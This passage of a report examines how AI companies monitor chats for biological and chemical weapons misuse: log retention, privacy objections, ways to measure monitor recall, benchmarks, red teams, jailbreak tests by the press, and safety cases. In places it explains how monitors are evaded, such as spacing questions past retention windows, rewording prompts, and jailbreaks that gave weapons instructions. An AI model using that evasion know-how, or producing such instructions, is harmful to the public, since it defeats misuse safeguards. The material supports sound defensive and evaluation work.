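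Short retention works well against an attacker who moves quickly. Suppose someone asks four questions, three weeks apart, each about a different stage of a weapons effort. A 30-day window would never contain more than two of them. If the monitor flags each question when it arrives, the operator can keep all four. But if the first two look innocent, the operator will delete them before the others make them significant. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months, so a 30-day limit would cover only the shorter end of that range.

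Keeping scores after deleting the text would preserve part of the pattern. The operator might still have four entries, each with a date, a stage and a score. These would justify a closer look at the next question but not a suspension, because a vaccine team could produce the same entries. The entries are also sensitive, since a leak could connect people's names with biological weapons.

The operator could instead keep only conversations that the topic classifier marks as biology or chemistry. If those made up 5% of traffic, it could delete the other 95% immediately. OpenAI's 2025 classifier recognised 96% of biology exchanges, so about 4% of them would be lost. That seems a good tradeoff if the operator is monitoring only for weapons. Anthropic would need to keep more because its rule also covers hacking and data extortion.

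Google turns logs from a specialised cybersecurity version of Gemini into anonymised "shingles", another kind of partial record. Shingles are generally short, overlapping pieces of text that software can compare to find near-copies. Comparing them could reveal a user who sends hundreds of versions of one prompt, but a user who rewrites each request from scratch would be harder to detect.

Restricting reviewers' access has few drawbacks. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval each time they view requests, and they retrieve specific requests by number on secure computers. For services running in Europe, the reviewers are also in Europe. These controls prevent idle browsing, though an investigator following a network of linked accounts would need many separate approvals. Anthropic limits access to a small group and records every viewing in a log that reviewers can't alter. Such a log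 deters snooping only if someone other than the reviewers' own managers checks it.

Technology may eventually replace some of this trust. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes running safety checks in protected hardware that hides data even from the company operating it. A technique called remote attestation would let customers confirm which software was running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are especially difficult because an operator needs to change its classifier quickly when someone finds a jailbreak, but customers would have to verify each new version.

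### The objections and the replies

Civil libertarians object to searching everyone to find a few people. The police can't open every letter in a city to look for a bomb plot, and a conversation with a chatbot can be more revealing than a letter. The scanned users have done nothing suspicious, and most have no practical way to refuse. Careful attackers can switch to open-weight models, so the monitoring mostly covers people who had no reason to avoid it.

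Critics also expect monitoring to expand to other subjects. Once a company has built software that reads every conversation, adding another category takes little extra work, and governments will propose categories of their own. A system built to find weapons could also be used to look for illegal abortions, undocumented migrants or criticism of a ruling party. Operators have already widened their monitoring, which supports the critics' prediction, though each addition may be sensible. Anthropic's real-time classifiers began with biological weapons in 2025, and companies now also look across conversations for cyberattacks and violence.

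Operators reply that AI conversations differ from letters because a postal service only carries a message, whereas an AI model may write the dangerous instructions itself. A company that supplied them would share responsibility for what followed, so it has to check what its model writes. A successful biological attack could also kill many people who never agreed to bear that risk for the sake of users' privacy.

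Supporters of monitoring can also argue that less of it would mean more refusals. An operator that can't follow a pattern across conversations has to treat each dual-use question as though the answer might complete a weapon, so vaccine researchers would get fewer answers. A laboratory may reasonably prefer having its logs stored for a month under restricted access to using a model that won't discuss its work. On this view, monitoring is still useful even though attackers can switch to open models, because it forces them to use weaker tools.

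The replies justify scanning better than storage. An operator needs to check what its model is about to write, and can do so without keeping most of the text. It has less reason to store millions of unrelated conversations on the chance that one becomes relevant, and even less reason to keep a rejected alert for years.

The replies also don't address the worry that the logs will be used for other purposes. An operator could promise in its contracts to use weapons logs only to investigate weapons and threats to life, and let an outside inspector check the access records against that promise. The operator would lose some chances to catch other crimes. A court could still demand whatever the operator had stored, so the promise would protect users most if it also kept very little data.

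## Testing whether the monitor works

Scanning everyone's conversations is easier to justify if the monitor catches the few dangerous users. But the share of them it catches, called recall, is the hardest figure to measure. An operator can estimate precision by checking what share of alerts are correct, but recall also depends on how many harmful users the monitor never flagged, which nobody knows.

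The two-stage monitor in the invented service caught 8 of 10 attackers, a recall of 80%. A real operator who caught 8 wouldn't know how many attackers there were in total. If there were 50, recall would be 16%, but the alert queue would look the same. Similarly, the hundreds of ChatGPT users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation are only the ones OpenAI found, since The Decoder reports that the company suspended their accounts.

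An arrest occasionally gives an operator a real case to test its monitor against. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes a physician in Gujarat, India, whom police accused of trying to make a lethal toxin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI responded that, based on public reports, he had looked for information already available online. That response addresses how much the model helped him, but not whether the monitor had flagged him. Operators could check whether their monitor had flagged the person after every such arrest, but there are far too few arrests to estimate recall.

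### Planting test conversations

An operator can create its own test cases by having specialists write conversations that imitate a weapons effort and send them through ordinary accounts without telling the reviewers. If the monitor flags 170 of 200, its recall on conversations of this kind is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%. The operator can also measure how long reviewers take to suspend each account.

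Planted conversations also reveal whether the monitor is running at all. Anthropic's weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for 11 months. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that outside vendors had vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Testing the classifier on its own would have found nothing wrong. One planted conversation a week on each platform would probably have exposed the gap almost immediately, because no alert would have arrived.

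Specialists who plant test conversations can include only the attacks they can imagine. A tester may ask every question in one afternoon from a new account, while a real attacker may spread the questions over two months on an account with years of ordinary history. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Recall on planted conversations is therefore more likely to overstate recall on real attacks than to understate it.

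### A shared benchmark

If every operator writes its own tests, outsiders can't compare the results. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues proposed a common benchmark for monitors of AI agents. It includes the split-up harmful tasks described earlier, as well as prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it.

| Part of the benchmark | Transcripts |
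|---|---|
| Harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests, with harmless counterparts | 1,165 |
| The same harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Conversations in which the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Hidden instructions, which the agent obeys or ignores | 2,828 |

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. One measure was the chance that a monitor would score a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. A monitor that judged all the requests together reached 96% on split tasks but only 52% on hidden instructions. In the hidden-instruction test, the harmless conversations contained the same malicious text as the harmful ones and differed only in that the agent ignored it. A monitor that judged the agent's latest action reached 95% on split tasks and 98.5% on hidden instructions.

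The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms. Even the best one raised its first alarm at the right time in only about half of the split tasks. Allowing alarms up to four messages early improved the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points, so many of the mistimed alarms were only slightly early. The labels for the correct timing are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm began, and when two models labelled the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

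The benchmark is a good way to compare designs, but it doesn't measure how well any of them would catch a weapons effort. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good result doesn't show a monitor could withstand someone trying to evade it. A biological version would need many working scientists among its harmless users. An independent body would also have to keep the test conversations private, because attackers could otherwise practise on them.

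### Red teams and bug bounties

Expert red teams look for attacks the operator has not thought of. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told The New York Times that an AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before release. The chatbot gave him a plan for an attack that answered questions he had not thought to ask. The company added some protections, which he considered insufficient, but a confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product, so outsiders can't check whether the company fixed the problem.

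A red team can show that a weakness exists, but not how many real attackers would find it. Failing to find a weakness is only weak evidence that there is none, because a few specialists working for a week can't try everything that millions of users might.

Bug bounties pay a larger group of outsiders to report weaknesses. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's finished classifier system. But when nobody reports a new one, the operator can't tell whether the system is secure, the reward is too small, or someone has found one and sold it elsewhere. The outside firms that watch black markets for Anthropic therefore look for jailbreaks as well as stolen logins. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests buying jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice attacker could afford them.

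These exercises mostly test whether a dangerous answer gets through, not whether a reviewer would later notice the user. Suspending testers after every alert would be realistic, but the testers would then spend much of their time opening new accounts. Clymer and colleagues would instead let them continue, tell them when they would have lost an account and add a time penalty to their results. A separate team would measure how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

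### Reading unflagged conversations

The most obvious way to find missed cases is to read a random sample of what the monitor ignored. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the chance of this result would be:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 harmful conversations in 100 million. When a sample of *n* conversations contains no harmful cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. The table assumes each conversation takes five minutes to read.

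| Conversations read, none harmful | Highest plausible rate | Possible harmful cases in 100 million | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 2.5 million hours |

The review in the last row would take one person about 1,500 working years. Even these limits hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognised only half, each limit would double.

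Reading a random sample of accounts is also unlikely to find any attackers the monitor missed. If the invented service's monitor missed 2 attackers among 10 million accounts, a random sample of 3,000 accounts would have a 0.06% chance of including at least one of them.

Reviewers can learn more by sampling where missed cases are likely to be. Suppose 100,000 of the 100 million conversations scored just below the alert threshold. If reviewers read 3,000 of those and found nothing harmful, the upper limit for that group would be about 100 missed cases. This would take the same 250 hours as the random sample but give a much tighter limit on missed cases in that group.

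If operators review only conversations that the monitor scored as somewhat suspicious, the result will apply only to those conversations. A well-disguised request might receive a very low score and never enter the sample. Operators should therefore also choose cases by evidence that doesn't depend on the score, such as a device or payment card shared with a banned account. A small random sample of everything else would still be worthwhile, because it might reveal a large problem that nobody expected.

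A second AI model can help choose which chats human reviewers read, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Anthropic's review of its contractors' chats. Operators could regularly use a model this way to look for missed cases in stored traffic that their monitors had cleared, but only before they deleted it. With a 30-day retention limit, they could look back no more than 30 days.

### Comparing two detectors

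Evaluators can also use two detectors to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of those they catch again.

Suppose reviewers confirm that a text monitor flagged 40 harmful users and an activation probe flagged 30, with 24 users on both lists. The text monitor caught 24 of the probe's 30 users, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all harmful users, there were 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different people, so both monitors missed about four.

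This calculation works only if the detectors miss users independently. If another 50 attackers disguised their wording in a way that got past both detectors, the lists would not change, but the true total would be 100 and the text monitor's recall would be 40%, not 80%. Detectors trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same users. An operator could reduce this problem by comparing a text monitor with a search based on account data, which disguised wording would not affect.

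Weapons cases are also so rare that the estimate could be very unstable. If one list had four users, the other had three, and two users were on both, the estimated total would be six. If only one user were on both, it would be 12.

### What press tests show

Journalists and outside experts can test public chatbots without the operator's permission. Scientists gave the New York Times transcripts of more than a dozen conversations with chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One thought some of the proposed methods of spreading infection were "remarkably creative and realistic". Another said the logistical advice could help skilled biologists plan an attack.

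The companies replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that producing plausible text is different from giving someone what they would need to act. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including one that had produced 8,000 words of partly inaccurate instructions for making a virus. The conversations show that safeguards can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the scientists chose which ones to share.

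NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports that one jailbreak worked on o4-mini in 93% of tests and on GPT-5-mini in 49%. Two open-weight OpenAI models gave clear instructions in response to 243 of 250 harmful requests. GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests, but with so few tests, its true failure rate could have been as high as 14%. Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok also refused NBC's questions about making weapons.

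A model can give instructions that don't work. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed 10 answers from one of the open-weight models. Many of the individual steps seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together.

The technology company Cisco later tried to obtain information about biological weapons from 15 models. Its success rate also varied widely by model, from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web.

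These tests show how the models answered but little about log review. The New York Times and NBC News do not report whether any company flagged or suspended the testers' accounts. OpenAI told NBC that users who repeatedly asked such questions might lose their accounts, but the published results don't show whether this happens.

A journalist could test log review by using a new account over several weeks and recording any warning or suspension. If the account stayed open, that wouldn't prove the monitor had failed, because a reviewer might have recognised the journalist and closed the case. The company would have to disclose what its records showed to settle the question.

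### Building a safety case

Operators need more than a good estimate of recall to know how much risk remains. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

In their example, specialists first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get answers to those requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. The developer adds the time that suspensions would cost and compares the total with how long real attackers would be willing to continue. The annual risk is:

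risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected harm from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is their chance of success if they spend time *t*. The integral gives the average chance of success across attackers. The risk the AI adds is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no AI model.

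Safeguards reduce the risk by making each answer take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and could get two a day from an unguarded model, finishing in 30 days. If getting past the blocks adds a day per answer, the total rises to 90 days. If reviewers also suspend the account after every 25 answers and each replacement takes 15 days to open, the attacker loses two accounts and needs 120 days.

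The table uses invented figures. It assumes 10 attempts a year, with a 10% chance of success for attackers who persist for the required time and no chance for the others.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Expected successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 200 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Blocking only | 90 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Blocking, with suspension after every 50 answers | 105 | 7% | 0.07 |
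| Blocking, with suspension after every 25 answers | 120 | 5% | 0.05 |

With the faster suspensions, the model adds 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. But if the monitor never notices half of the attackers, those face only the blocks, and the expected number of successful attacks rises to 0.075 a year, halfway between 0.05 and 0.1. Reviewers who took until the sixtieth answer to suspend an account would not reduce the risk.

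The developer must also respond when the safeguards get worse. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer could stay below it by fixing the problem or restricting access within one month. They warn that a month would be too long if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

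The result depends on guesses about how many people will try and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. The model covers only novices with less than $30,000. Its main advantage is that critics can see which guesses matter and change them.

A safety case can also fail because a simple assumption is wrong. The example safety case assumes that safeguards will stay in place, based on the developer's own commitments and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. That assumption failed on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the company's own setting kept the classifiers off. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes evidence on how available universal jailbreaks were and how the company dealt with them. By then, the classifiers had been off on the contractor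 platforms for about nine months.

### What outside assessors can inspect

Operators have recently given outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

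METR's first assessment under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they can't check. A report on a weapons monitor might need even more redactions, because its details could help an attacker.

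Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which is better placed to assess biological safeguards. SecureBio tests models' biological capabilities and safeguards before release, and has assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also gives US and UK government testers ongoing access to its systems so they can look for weaknesses in its safeguards. This work can show whether dangerous answers get through, but checking whether reviewers catch misuse by live users would require a different test.

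OpenAI announced its own pilot in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors and includes "monitoring systems" in their work. That phrase could cover monitoring queries for weapons misuse, but it could also refer to systems that detect misbehaviour by the AI itself.

Two assessors have published plans that concern the AI's behaviour and do not include the review of biological or chemical alerts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception.

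OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Measuring recall would require more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports. An assessor could plant test conversations through accounts that the operator's reviewers don't know about, then measure how many the monitor flags and how long the operator takes to suspend the accounts. The assessor wouldn't need to read any real user's conversations, could repeat the test with each new model, and could publish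 the overall results without disclosing the thresholds or the test conversations.
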